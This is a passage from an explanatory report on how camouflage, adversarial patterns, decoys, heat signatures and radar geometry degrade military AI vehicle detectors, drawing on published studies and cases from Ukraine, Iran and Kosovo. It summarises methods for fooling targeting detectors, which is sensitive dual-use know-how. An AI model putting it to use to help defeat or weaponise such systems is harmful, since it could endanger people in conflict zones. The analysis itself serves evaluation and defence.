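The detector scored 86.6 without camouflage and 56.8 with it. Scores were lowest with foliage (54.1), followed by netting (60.4) and multi-spectral covers (75.4). Stein and colleagues attribute this order to shape. Branches and nets break up the silhouette and the edges inside it, while a multi-spectral cover fits closely and mainly changes the surface. This is consistent with the view that hiding an outline hurts recognition more than altering a texture. But the multi-spectral score covers four vehicle classes and the uncamouflaged score covers seven, so some of the difference between them could come from the choice of vehicles.

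The researchers then tried to recover the detector's lost performance without training it on real pictures of camouflaged vehicles. They used text prompts to make an image-editing model cover the vehicles in their training pictures with foliage, nets or multi-spectral covers, and removed results with faults such as an enlarged or missing gun barrel. As a crude alternative, they drew black bars across the original pictures, hiding 20% to 40% of each. The best mixture was one quarter altered pictures and three quarters originals.

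| Training pictures | No camouflage | All camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multi-spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 86.6 | 56.8 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| Originals and black bars | 87.5 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| Originals and edited-in camouflage | 87.7 | 69.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |

Training on the edited pictures raised the overall score to 69.9, recovering a little under half of the loss. Training with black bars, which look nothing like camouflage, produced almost half of that improvement. So much of the original problem was that the detector had never been trained to identify a vehicle from part of its shape. Neither kind of training lowered the score on vehicles without camouflage.

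Training on edited pictures did not help with multi-spectral covers. The detector's score on them fell from 75.4 to 70.9, though scores varied by several points between training runs, so the decline may not be real. The editing model had probably been trained on many pictures of branches and nets but very few of military covers, and it drew the covers badly. After the researchers adjusted it using 14 real photographs of such covers, the detector's score on them rose to 76.5. That score reached 79.8 when edited pictures made up half of the training set, but the overall score fell to 64.9. A military facing a new kind of cover would probably need at least a few real photographs of it.

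For the detector that Stein and colleagues used, this is evidence at the third step of the scale, but the test conditions still differ from those of a drone over a road. The pictures are mostly close-ups taken from the ground, and the vehicles generally remain easy to see. The detector mainly had trouble identifying the type of vehicle, for instance telling one self-propelled howitzer from another. That confusion wouldn't matter for a drone allowed to attack any armoured vehicle, so a fall of 30 points in mAP doesn't mean that it would miss 30% more targets. However, a net could hide far more from a camera several hundred metres up, where the whole vehicle may fill only a few dozen pixels.

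The camouflaged and uncamouflaged pictures also show different vehicles in different places, so background and lighting may account for part of the drop. All the results come from one detector, and the team acknowledges that the gains from edited pictures might not carry over to other detectors.

### A car wrapped in a computed pattern

Adversarial patterns have a longer record of success in digital images than outdoors. In the preprint *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, Di, Cai and colleagues (2026) at a research institute in Xi'an describe what they believe is the first measured test of a pattern covering a full-size car. They wrapped a Peugeot 307 in printed matt film and photographed it from all sides, at two distances and from a rooftop about two storeys up. Including pictures of the car before wrapping, they had 394 images.

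They ran these through six publicly available detectors, all trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. None had been trained specifically on the car or the pattern. The table shows the share of cars each detector missed.

| Detector | Plain car | Patterned car | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 3.87% | 17.00% | +13.13 |
| YOLOv8 | 4.66% | 10.50% | +5.84 |
| YOLO11 | 4.39% | 7.35% | +2.96 |
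| RT-DETR | 0.00% | 2.50% | +2.50 |
| SSD | 14.10% | 12.70% | −1.40 |
| Faster R-CNN | 13.60% | 10.40% | −3.20 |

The pattern clearly worked against YOLOv5, whose miss rate more than quadrupled. The other results are less certain. SSD and Faster R-CNN missed the car less often with the pattern on it, and one reason the researchers suggest is that the two sets of photographs were taken about a week apart. If a change in light or camera position can lower a miss rate by three points, it could also explain the three-point increases for YOLO11 and RT-DETR, which amount to about six of the roughly 200 pictures of each version of the car.

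The team had computed the pattern against YOLOv3, an older relative of YOLOv5. The newer models in the family may be less affected by it because they are better detectors or because they have less in common with YOLOv3, but the experiment can't show which. The researchers also didn't test a car with an ordinary bold design, such as zebra stripes, so it is unclear how many of YOLOv5's errors came from the computed pattern and how many from the surface simply being unfamiliar.

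The pattern had looked far more effective in simulation, where it raised YOLOv5's miss rate by 31 points, from 29% to 60%, and RT-DETR's by 50 points, from 13% to 63%. On the real car, it raised YOLOv5's miss rate by 13 points and RT-DETR's by 2.5. In tests on a small-scale model, RT-DETR missed the patterned version much more often than the plain one, but YOLOv5 missed it less often.

Di and colleagues offer several reasons for the gap. The pattern was designed for a car of a different shape, so they had to stretch and crop it, and enlarging it from 1:24 scale blurred its details. Printer ink and sunlight then changed its colours. The windows, wheels and headlights were left uncovered and still looked like parts of a car. The detectors were also trained on a huge variety of photographs, which may have made them rely on shape. The pattern seemed even less effective in the evening, when YOLOv5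 missed 7.6% of the patterned cars, presumably because the camera could not pick out fine detail. However, there are no evening figures for the plain car.

The study's most suggestive but least supported results are for the overhead view, which is how drones see a vehicle. In 26 overhead pictures, different detectors labelled the car a snowboard, a bottle or a cell phone. The pattern ought to work better from that angle because the patterned roof fills most of the view and the wheels are hidden. But the study gives no miss rates for these pictures and no results for the plain car from the same height. Everyday photographs show few cars from directly overhead, so detectors trained on them might mislabel an ordinary car too.

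### Patches that are easier to find than the vehicle

A conspicuous pattern can also reveal the object it is meant to hide. Van Etten (2022) studied this in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*. Most work at the time concerned patches, which are small adversarial patterns that cover only part of an object. He first digitally pasted ten patches that other researchers had designed to hide people or aircraft onto satellite images. A detector trained to find the patches did so almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.999. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if precision and recall are both high.

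He then computed 24 new patches to hide cars, vans, buses and trucks in drone photographs, again pasting them on digitally. The patches lowered the vehicle detector's average F1 from 0.55 to 0.38. But a second detector, trained on ten of the patches, found all 24 with an average F1 of 0.68, so the patches were about 24% easier to detect than the undisguised vehicles. Large, opaque patches hid vehicles best but were also the easiest to detect.

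This result suggests a defence: run a patch detector alongside the vehicle detector and treat any patch as a sign of something worth hiding. Newdick makes a similar argument about the Russian trucks. Nothing else on the battlefield looks like them, so a drone could be trained to search for the stripes.

Two of Van Etten's patches show the limits of this idea. They were black and white, unlike the patches used to train the patch detector, and it found them with F1 scores of only 0.13 and 0.12. A patch detector is itself a recognition model, so a new design can defeat it, just as stripes might defeat a truck detector. Bystanders are also at risk, because a system trained too hard on one pattern might flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building, as Marijan warned in the France 24 report republished by Modern Ghana.

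Newer patterns are less conspicuous. In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026), a project funded by the US Army Research Laboratory, Fang, Gong and colleagues computed patterns that imitate the surroundings, so that a car in a car park looks like the nearby trees. On overhead pictures of cars in New Zealand, one detector's average precision dropped from 98.3 to 18.3 when the cars matched their immediate surroundings. Two older kinds of patch left it at 89.2 and 96.5. The new patterns also worked on detectors that were not used to compute them. YOLOv5's average precision, for example, fell from 97.4 to below 40.

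These results come from edited pictures, and the simulated results for the Peugeot looked impressive too. In their only physical test, Fang and colleagues projected the patterns onto small 3D-printed models in front of a smartphone. Detection confidence clearly dropped, but using a projector avoids the problems of paint, film and sunlight. A pattern that matches one spot is also of little use once the truck drives elsewhere. The team therefore made a second version that imitates something common to the whole scene, such as grass, and it lowered the same score to 27.5. Because these patterns blend in as well as confuse the software, part of the effect may be ordinary camouflage.

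How well a pattern transfers from one detector to another is hard to predict. *VFACamou* (Yan, Liu et al., 2026) compared patterned clothing on simulated people. One older design hid its wearer from YOLOv8 in 48% of cases but from YOLOv9 in only about 0.1%. The paper's own design, computed against the Faster R-CNN detector, hid the wearer from that detector in 93% of cases and from YOLOv9 in 56%. An army that doesn't know which detector its opponent uses therefore can't tell how well a pattern will work.

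### Why a net may matter more than a computed pattern

The TNO study and the Peugeot study report the same strict form of average precision, and their detectors started with almost the same scores. Camouflage lowered the TNO detector's score from 86.6 to 56.8. In the Peugeot study, the computed pattern lowered YOLOv5's score from 88.1 to 86.1, while YOLOv8 and RT-DETR scored slightly higher on the patterned car than on the plain one.

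The contrast exaggerates the difference, partly because the TNO detector had to name one military vehicle among 15 classes, which is much harder than finding a car. Average precision can also change little while misses increase, as Zlotnikov and colleagues found. In another example, YOLOv5 lost two points of average precision while its miss rate rose by 13.

The better argument for covering is that a branch in front of a wheel hides the wheel from every detector, and a software update won't reveal it. The branch also hides the wheel from the operator who reviews the alerts, whereas stripes or a bright patch may attract the operator's attention. Covering doesn't depend on fine detail reaching the camera, so dusk and distance should help it. It is also cheap and familiar. In complaining about automatic targeting in Ukraine, Matviyuk cited camouflage but did not mention special patterns.

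Nets and foliage suit vehicles that are parked or dug in, but they are less practical on a moving supply truck. The driver needs a clear windscreen and free wheels, and a heap of branches moving along a road would attract attention. Paint stays on at any speed, which may be why Russian crews tried it on trucks despite the doubts. A computed pattern would have the same advantage, and the evidence against such patterns outdoors comes largely from one car with a design made for another. If a drone-filmed test of one of the newer blending patterns on a full-size truck showed even half of the effect seen in edited pictures, the case for treating nets as the bigger problem would be much weaker.

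## Decoys that draw false detections

Decoy builders try to make an object that isn't a truck resemble the trucks in the training images as closely as possible, whereas nets and painted stripes work by making a real truck stop looking like them.

The resulting errors can come with high confidence scores. Software that checks for unusual images might flag a picture of a striped truck, but a picture of a good inflatable tank looks like any other tank picture. Many models also have no class for an imitation tank, so they can only label a decoy as something real. FlightGlobal (2020) quotes Will Roper, then head of acquisition at the US Air Force, as saying that an AI program, unlike a person, "doesn't have the wherewithal to know that its choice is shallow or forced". Roper was talking about things a model has never seen before, which may get lower confidence scores than a good decoy.

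An enemy could in principle cause the same false alert by printing a computed pattern on a harmless object, as with the turtle that a computer mistook for a rifle. But making a model give a chosen wrong answer seems harder than making it miss an object. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) tested printable patterns on the hulls of uncrewed boats. A pattern designed with full access to the model hid the boat from a small detector in 6 of 33 images and from a larger one in 8 of 35, but no pattern made any detector give a boat a harmless label. This is weak evidence that building a lookalike is more dependable, because the samples are small and the test tried to disguise a military object rather than fake one.

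### What has to match

How good a decoy must be depends on how much detail the camera captures. Suppose a camera with a 30-degree field of view and an image 1,920 pixels wide is looking at the side of an inflatable tank. The hull is 7 metres long, and its edges curve over about 15 centimetres where steel would have a sharp corner.

| Distance | Width covered by one pixel | Pixels along the hull | Pixels across the curved edge |
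|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 m | 84 cm | 8 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 m | 28 cm | 25 | 0.5 |
| 300 m | 8 cm | 84 | 2 |
| 100 m | 3 cm | 251 | 5 |

Edges like these gave away some Russian decoys in 2023. The US military news site Sandboxx describes Ukrainian drone footage of three decoy T-72 tanks under a light cover of branches, with puffy, rounded hulls and turrets. The camera in the table could not have recorded that rounding from a kilometre away. Two US Army air-defence officers, Trevor Alexander and Christopher Burlison, write for the Modern War Institute that jamming and air defences push both sides towards cheap drones and low-resolution pictures, so video from the front is often worse than the table suggests.

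Outline and size therefore matter most, since they remain visible when a target fills only a few dozen pixels. A model might mistake a wooden frame with a barrel, turret, hull and tracks for a different type of tank from the one it imitates, but as with the camouflaged vehicles that Stein and colleagues tested, that error wouldn't matter for a drone hunting any armoured vehicle. To check size, the software has to know how far away the object is, because a half-size dummy at half the distance fills the same number of pixels.

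The other requirements depend on who or what is looking:

- A thermal camera will show a cold tank among warm ones, so some inflatables contain heat packs or another heat source.
- The setting has to fit. Alexander and Burlison describe Ukrainian teams who stay near a fake Patriot air-defence battery, shift its radar and launchers about, and tend to it after a strike. Because some networks take much of their score from the background, as the MSTAR radar tests showed, a plausible setting might also raise a model's score directly.
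- Real vehicles move. The Czech firm Inflatech mounts decoys on small radio-controlled tracked platforms, the Kyiv Post reports, and a Kyiv company is putting dummy tanks on civilian trucks. A model that examines one frame at a time won't notice a tank that never moves, but an analyst who returns to the same spot for a week might.
- A tank that drove to its position leaves ruts in soft ground, and an inflatable that four soldiers carried there doesn't.

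People combine all these clues with what they know about the war, while a model uses whichever clues helped it during training. The model may therefore give a high score to a dummy that looks ridiculous to a person, or miss a convincing one because it lacks a texture the model relies on.

### Launchers and tanks in Ukraine

The public record of decoys in Ukraine contains good evidence that they have fooled people, but no case that reaches the third step of the evidence scale, where a model's output shows that the model was wrong.

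Forces News' *From bouncy castles to the battlefield* describes a video, released by Russia, of a drone homing in on what looked like a Ukrainian M270 rocket launcher but was one of Viktor Talanov's inflatable decoys. The Kyiv Post has a similar story from August 2024, possibly about the same strike. Russian forces had lost sight of a real M270 after it fired in support of the Kursk operation. One of their drones then found what seemed to be the launcher among trees in the Sumy region, and they fired a $3 million Iskander-M ballistic missile at it. A blogger in Prague identified the target as an Inflatech decoy.

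If the identification is right, this is a second-step case, because someone ordered the launch. The evidence comes from the decoy's designer and a blogger. The setting also helped the decoy, since the Russians had just seen a real launcher nearby and expected to find it again.

A wooden decoy also worked in 2024, when a Russian Lancet, a drone that circles before diving at a target, destroyed a mock Leopard 2A4 under camouflage netting in the Donetsk region, according to Euromaidan Press's summary of a Forbes report. The account doesn't mention any recognition software, so this case also reaches only the second step. The inflatable T-72s with the rounded edges reach only the first. An X account cited by Sandboxx says that such decoys contain heat packs and are especially effective at night, but the footage became public after somebody had recognised them as fakes.

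Alexander and Burlison make a broader argument from Russian claims. By May 2025 Russian officials said they had destroyed at least five Patriot systems, and later that year they claimed as many as five more. Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October and was still using them. Decoys would explain why the claims exceed the number delivered, but so would exaggeration or counting each damaged launcher as a whole system.

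### Aircraft painted on concrete

A satellite picture from 29 September 2023 showed the outline of a Tu-95MS bomber painted on the apron at Engels-2, with a second outline half finished beside it. TWZ's *Tu-95 Decoys Are Being Painted On Russian Air Base's Apron* reported that the painting nearly matched the real aircraft's shape from above, including the dark cockpit. Mind.ua's *At the Engels airfield, Russians draw bombers on the ground* reported that the paintings attracted attention because they cast no shadow. Ukrinform's *Russia applying decoy to save warplanes from Ukrainian strikes* reported that British intelligence later identified fake fighters at Kirovskoe in occupied Crimea and similar decoys at 12 or more other bases.

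Any good satellite picture exposes the painted decoys, but Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist at the Royal United Services Institute, says in RUSI's *Russia painted fake fighter jets at its airfields, new satellite images show* that they are likely meant to divert one-way attack drones rather than fool satellites. These drones use simple cameras to recognise the shape of an aircraft. Africk suggests the same aim in *Russia adds decoys to air bases near Ukraine* and adds that Ukrainian drones had attacked Engels-2 and Dyagilevo before the decoys appeared there.

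The reading makes technical sense because a painted aircraft, seen from straight above by an ordinary camera, has the right outline and size and sits where aircraft park. It lacks height, shadow and heat, but a model trained only on outlines would not use those cues. At Engels-2, the tyres on the wings would complement the painted bombers by making the real aircraft harder to recognise.

None of these reports describes a drone diving at a painted aircraft. Janes quotes Ukraine's security service on a raid against Russian air bases in which some drones lost their signal and carried on "using artificial intelligence along a preplanned route" towards designated targets. But a painting could fool a drone only if the drone was searching the airfield for aircraft shapes, and a drone flying a planned route to a chosen target is not doing that.

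Russian crews have sometimes undermined their own painted decoys. The Aviationist's *Russian Helicopters Land On Painted Decoy Fighter Silhouettes Undermining Deception Attempt* (2024) shows an attack helicopter parked on top of a painted Su-30 fighter.

### Mannequins by the road

In November 2026, photographs appeared of pickup trucks parked along roads in occupied Ukraine with uniformed mannequins and mock machine guns. They imitate the mobile groups that Russia uses to shoot down drones. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories*, which relays The Moscow Times, links the mannequins to the campaign against supply trucks and to Hornet-2 drones with machine vision, but notes that there is no reliable data on whether they work. Berliner Zeitung's *Russische Truppen sollen KI-Drohnen mit Puppen in Uniform täuschen* attributes the theory that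 the mannequins are meant to fool AI to Exilenova+, a Ukrainian monitoring channel that posted a 12-second video of such positions.

Mannequins were used in this war before that theory appeared. UNIAN's *Росіяни розставляють на передовій манекени-приманки для fpv-дронів*, relaying The Telegraph, described earlier ones in a wooded area that were probably meant for human drone pilots. Keir Giles of the think tank Chatham House said they could make pilots doubt whether they were attacking the right target. A Ukrainian special-forces source reported fake soldiers around Kherson as early as 2022. The new mannequins may be meant for machines, pilots or both, and they too are at the first step.

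Giles's point also applies to recognition models. Once operators know that some figures on their screens are dummies, they may reject correct alerts, so decoys can cause misses even when the model detects every soldier.

### Iran in 2026

The most credible report from the fighting in Iran is a New York Times article of 3 April 2026, summarised in the Zambian Observer's *U.S. Intelligence*. It said that Iran had deployed many decoys, including dummy missile launchers, and that American intelligence analysts could not tell how many of the launchers hit by US and Israeli strikes were real. If some were dummies, they had fooled a person or a system before the strike. The summary doesn't say whether recognition software helped choose the targets.

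Another story spread much further on thinner evidence. On 4 March the Israeli military published a video of a strike on an Iranian aircraft, and social media users decided that the target was a painting, mainly because the explosion didn't tear off the rotor blades. Soha's *Iran lừa Mỹ và Israel?* reports that Patricia Marins, an independent defence analyst, also thought the supposed Mi-17 helicopter might be a distorted drawing on concrete, but notes that neither the US nor Israel had confirmed any such hit. Experts cited in NDTV's *हेलीकॉप्टर की पेंटिंग, गुब्बारे वाले टैंक* objected that ordinary paint was unlikely to produce the heat and shadow in the video. It is therefore unclear whether there was a painting at all.

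The United States used its own decoys over Iran. Newdick and Rogoway (2026) describe wreckage from a small flying decoy launched by aircraft in *ADM-160 Miniature Air Launched Decoy Wreckage A Reminder Of Ongoing Spying*.

### Testing a model on real decoys

A public test of recognition models against decoys would be fairly simple to run. Someone would have to put decoys and real vehicles in the same field, fly a sensor over them, and publish how many of each the model flagged. The nearest public example is a June 2026 event at which the Danish Armed Forces and ICEYE, a Finnish radar satellite company, worked on detecting decoys. ICEYE sells recognition software trained on its own radar images, and its *What Danish military training revealed about SAR and decoys* quotes a customer who was "impressed". Customer praise can't replace measurements of how often the software classifies decoys as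 real and how often it classifies real vehicles as decoys. Both rates are needed because a system could avoid nearly all false detections by labeling too many real vehicles as decoys.

### The disputed tanks of Kosovo

The best-documented count of strikes on decoys comes from a war without recognition models. NATO bombed Yugoslav forces in Kosovo for 78 days in 1999, and afterwards a team tried to establish what its pilots had hit. The pilots had reported 181 strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. Castle (1999), in *Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence*, gives the breakdown:

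| Finding | Strikes |
|---|---|
| Wreck found on site | 26 |
| Hit supported by other sources | 67 |
| Duplicate report | 19 |
| Impossible to confirm | 60 |
| Decoy | 9 |

Excluding duplicates, there were 162 strikes, and nine of them (6%) hit decoys. If every unconfirmed strike had also hit a decoy, the share would be 43%. The true share is probably much closer to 6%, since a bomb can leave no evidence for many reasons, but the count isn't enough to confirm this. The assessment listed 25 strikes on decoys across all types of mobile target.

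These figures were bitterly disputed. Newsweek wrote in 2000 that NATO had destroyed only 14 tanks, while NATO claimed 93 successful strikes. Part of the gap depends on what counts as a tank. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (2000) explains that the 26 wrecks were 14 tanks and 12 self-propelled guns, which look like tanks from the air. The other 67 claimed hits had no matching wreck. The US Air Force said that the Serbs had weeks to tow away damaged vehicles before anybody came to look. A letter to the magazine ridiculed this and argued that pilots had probably mistaken other military vehicles, and even civilian ones, for tanks. Yugoslavia's arms-control declarations listed 1,025 tanks before the war and 1,016 after it, which favours the sceptics, although nobody independent checked the total and the Yugoslavs could have repaired damaged tanks.

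Decoys were only one possible explanation for a missing wreck. The Los Angeles Times (1999) reported that many of the supposedly damaged tanks were wood and plastic sheeting, which is hard to reconcile with NATO's count of nine decoys. At the least, decoys fooled some pilots, who often flew at around 15,000 feet (4.6 kilometres), where fine detail is hard to see. The Yugoslavs also seem to have learned that decoys worked, because a NATO pilot writing for NDU Press (2019) recalled seeing more of them as the war went on.

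### What a decoy costs both sides

A decoy that nobody attacks can be used again, so the simplest comparison is between its price and the price of whatever destroys it. The Ukrainian steel company Metinvest makes wood-and-metal dummies that cost about $1,000 each, according to Sandboxx. A War on the Rocks essay puts high-end inflatables of armoured vehicles at $10,000 to $100,000. The same essay gives $2,500 for a small attack drone with a thermal camera in 2024, and $400 for a mass-produced one before adding some sensors and the explosive. The table shows how many munitions the attacker must use before their total cost at least equals the decoy's.

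| Price of decoy | $400 drone | $2,500 drone | $3 million missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| $10,000 | 25 | 4 | 1 |
| $100,000 | 250 | 40 | 1 |

Few decoys would survive more than a hit or two, so a decoy that costs much more than the weapon it attracts loses its owner money. An inflatable decoy is worth its price if it draws an Iskander missile, but not if it draws only cheap drones. A War on the Rocks article concludes that a decoy meant to use up such drones should cost a fraction of $400, and reports no known decoy in use at that price. The exchange is more favorable in the air, where foam decoy drones with radar reflectors cost under $10,000 and can draw interceptors worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

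Besides using up a costly munition, a decoy makes the real target more likely to survive. If an attacker has a single missile that never misses and can't tell the $5 million air-defence launcher from one decoy beside it, the chance of losing the launcher falls from certainty to one half. That saves $2.5 million on average, 25 times the price of even a $100,000 inflatable. This is why expensive inflatables imitate rocket launchers and Patriot radars, while cheap wooden dummies often imitate guns.

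A decoy can also be useful after the enemy recognises it. Talanov told Forces News that his inflatables still cause doubt, particularly if their owners move them, because the drone crew then has to check again. Alexander and Burlison add that by the time somebody identifies a decoy, the real battery may have fired or left.

On the invented road from the earlier sections, fifty decoys raised the day's alerts from 120 to 160. If the operator can dismiss each of the 40 false alerts in ten seconds, they take less than seven minutes in total. If the drone has to turn back and descend for five minutes each time, they take three hours and twenty minutes, during which real trucks are passing somewhere else. One hypothesis in War on the Rocks is that decoys could also use up a classifier's capacity. This seems to be the smaller problem, since many detectors take about as long to process a frame with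 ten vehicles as a frame with one, so most of the burden falls on people.

### Good enough, and for how long

Alexander and Burlison argue that armies should stop trying to build perfect decoys. They say painted wood, scrap metal and parts from broken equipment are enough if the decoy looks real to a drone at altitude and a crew makes the site look occupied. Such decoys are cheap to replace, and a battery commander can have one built without waiting for a factory. The officers expect them to work against opponents better equipped than Russia, because jamming and a shortage of analysts would limit those opponents too.

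There are reasons to doubt that decoys work well. Drone operators can tell inflatable tanks from real ones fairly easily, according to Business Insider's *Inflatable tanks are being used on battlefields in Ukraine*. Once developers have labelled pictures of a crude decoy and retrained a model on them, every copy of that model can reject it, while a tired analyst may still be fooled. According to War on the Rocks, a new decoy should work for an unknown but probably short time before models trained on confirmed examples recognise it. Factory-made inflatables should lose the most effectiveness, since one set of photographs covers the whole product line. Dummies that soldiers build from scrap are less convincing individually, but they are harder for a model to learn as a group because they differ from one another.

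But retraining helps only if the sensor captures a difference between the decoy and the real tank. At 100 metres the inflatable's curved edge covers five pixels, which a model could probably learn to recognise with enough examples, but at a kilometre it covers only half a pixel. If nothing else distinguishes the decoy, the two images are practically the same, and the best a calibrated model can do is output the fraction of such images that show real tanks. With three decoys for every tank, the correct score for each object is 0.25.

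A ratio of three decoys to one real tank is plausible. In *Война муляжей и мистификаций*, Suciu cites a BBC report that more than half of some types of weapon deployed in Ukraine are imitations. Where decoys are this common, a model retrained to account for them may be worse for the operator than the old one. With an alert cut-off of 0.5, the old model flagged the tank and all three decoys. The retrained model gives all four a score of 0.25 and flags none of them, so it raises no false alerts but misses the tank. More training pictures from the same distance won't change that. The drone has to fly closer, where the enemy can more easily shoot it down, or carry a sensor that detects something the decoy's builders didn't imitate.

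## Heat, radar and changed tactics

A thermal camera can distinguish a cold inflatable tank from a real one with a warm engine, and radar can distinguish a bomber from a painting of one. Each sensor measures a different property of the target, so a disguise made for ordinary cameras may not work against thermal cameras or radar. The enemy can respond by altering heat and radar signatures too, or can leave the vehicle unaltered and change when, where and how it moves.

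### Heat and the time of day

An ordinary camera records reflected light. A thermal camera records infrared radiation that objects emit themselves, at wavelengths of 8 to 14 micrometres, and therefore works in total darkness, as *AdvDyn* (2026), a paper on deceiving infrared detectors, explains. The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the total power that each square metre of a surface emits:

M = εσT⁴

Here T is the absolute temperature, σ is a constant, and ε is the emissivity, which runs from 0 for a perfect mirror to 1 for a perfect emitter. A truck's bonnet at 60°C emits about 79% more than a road at 15°C with the same emissivity.

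A recognition model works from the contrast between the vehicle and its background, and from the pattern of warm parts. *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026) lists engines, exhausts, tracks and sun-heated structures as the useful cues. Some of these depend heavily on the hour, as these invented temperatures show:

| | Road | Body of a parked truck | Bonnet of a running truck |
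|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon | 40°C | 48°C | 75°C |
| Just after sunset | 27°C | 27°C | 60°C |
| Before dawn | 14°C | 9°C | 50°C |

In thermal images, the parked truck is brighter than the road in the afternoon, blends into it after sunset and is darker than it before dawn. A model trained on afternoon footage could miss the truck twice a night even if the enemy did nothing to hide it. If the driver deliberately parks with the engine off at those hours, the same change counts as adversary-induced shift. Developers may also have little footage from those hours, since *YOLOatr* (2025), a study of thermal target recognition, attributes the lack of large labelled collections of military infrared images to confidentiality.

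A running engine is much harder to hide. A diesel gives off more than half of its fuel's energy as heat, and a cover can only delay that heat, spread it out or redirect it. Covers therefore suit parked vehicles that have cooled. A low-emissivity coating makes a surface emit less thermal radiation at the same temperature, but it also reflects more of its surroundings, so it can look suspiciously cold under a clear, cold sky. Stein and colleagues tested multi-spectral covers only on photographs, so they did not measure the covers' effect on thermal recognition.

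Imitating heat has its own problems. *AdvDyn* notes that heating elements lose heat to the air and drain their power supply, and that their thermal image blurs as the warmth spreads. The paper is about patterns meant to confuse a detector, but the same physics applies to a heated decoy. Heat packs could keep a dummy tank warm for an evening, but someone would probably have to replace them to keep it warm for a week.

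Computed patterns can work in the infrared too. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) reports that people wearing cold patches defeated the person detector YOLOv3 in 92.59% of physical trials at distances from 4.8 to 8.4 metres. Di and colleagues used the same old model to compute their car pattern. The effect weakened with distance as the person appeared smaller in the image, and a drone usually watches from much farther than 8 metres.

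### Why a radar return depends on angle and shape

Radar sends out radio waves and measures the echoes, so a surface looks bright only if it reflects the waves back to the antenna. Engineers express the strength of the echo as a radar cross-section, in square metres. For a flat metal plate of area A that faces the radar squarely, it is 4πA²/λ², where λ is the wavelength. At a wavelength of 3 centimetres, a plate 30 centimetres square has a cross-section of about 113 square metres, more than a thousand times its real area. Turning the plate by three degrees makes almost all of the echo miss the antenna.

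Three plates that meet at right angles, like the corner of a box, bounce a radar wave back the way it came over a wide range of angles. A vehicle is a collection of plates, edges and corners, and on radar it appears as a handful of bright points.

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) makes such pictures by combining echoes collected along a flight path. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that even a small change in viewing direction can alter which points dominate. Viewing direction includes both the side of the vehicle facing the radar (azimuth) and how steeply the radar points down (depression angle). The survey also lists factors the enemy controls, including moving parts such as a turret, fitted equipment, materials and camouflage.

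Researchers have known this for decades. MSTAR, the 1990s radar collection from the first section, came with a standard test in which models train on images taken at 17 degrees and are tested on new ones taken at 15 degrees. The familiar scores of about 99% come from this test. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) describes harder versions that followed, including some with test images at 30 and 45 degrees and one with different variants of the BMP2 and T72 armoured vehicles. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) explains that the variants differ slightly in equipment, such as their side skirts.

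### Radar tests with larger changes

*ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced a much larger collection, covering 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene, and tested ten classifiers under several changes in conditions. The table gives the best score in each test, so its scores come from more than one classifier. Random guessing among the 40 types would score 2.5%.

| What differed between training and test | Best accuracy |
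|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency band | 89.2% |
| Polarization (orientation of the waves) | 84.6% |
| Depression angle: 15° in training, 30° to 60° in the test | 43.1% |
| Scene: open ground in training; town, factory or woodland in the test | 33.6% |
| Azimuth: one sixth of the circle in training, the rest in the test | 29.0% |

The radar's owner makes the two mildest changes. The enemy can cause the last two, since he decides where a truck stands and which way it faces. He can even influence the depression angle. From an aircraft 10 kilometres up, the depression angle to a truck 12 kilometres away along the ground is about 40 degrees. If a new air-defence battery keeps the aircraft 40 kilometres away, the angle drops to 14 degrees.

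Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured how much such a gap reduces accuracy. He trained networks on the same collection with a fixed number of pictures per vehicle type and tested them at angles missing from the training data. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% when it was 30 degrees away and 26% when it was 45 degrees away. Networks trained and tested at a single angle scored more than 80%. Spreading the same number of pictures over more angles didn't help. A network trained at 30 degrees alone scored 71.0% at 45 degrees, but one trained at both 15 and 30 degrees scored 63.9%, because fewer of its training pictures came from the angle nearest the test.

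Shaya also blanked out either the vehicle or its surroundings. With the vehicle removed, a network still identified the correct type out of 40 in 63.3% of cases, so the background helps reveal the vehicle type in the newer collection, as Li and colleagues found in MSTAR. Relying on the background reduced accuracy on unfamiliar scenes, where a network that saw the whole picture scored 22.8% and one that saw only the vehicle and its immediate surroundings scored 30.8%. An enemy who moves his trucks from a field into a factory yard may therefore benefit in two ways, because the buildings hide part of the radar return and the new background makes the network less accurate.

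A military usually has pictures of most vehicles at most angles but lacks some angles for a few. Shaya simulated this by withholding ten vehicle types at the test angle from the training data and keeping the other thirty. At a 45-degree gap, accuracy on the ten was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when the network had trained on no pictures of any vehicle at that angle. The network labeled 89.5% of the images of the ten as one of the other thirty types, apparently because it had learned that anything seen from that angle must be one of them. Shaya calls these confident misidentifications, although his published results give only the class chosen, not the confidence score.

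These accuracy figures probably exaggerate the difficulty of a simple military task. Many of the 40 types are similar cars and trucks, and confusing two trucks matters little if the task is to tell whether an object is a tank. The new tests also don't isolate changes in fitted equipment, so they add little to what the MSTAR variants can show about side skirts. Nobody in the tests was trying to deceive the radar, either. In 2022 a U.S. Naval Institute article claimed that no public research existed on deceiving radar classifiers the way researchers had deceived image classifiers. Zhou and colleagues now list deliberate interference among the field's open problems.

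### Drones that look alike on radar

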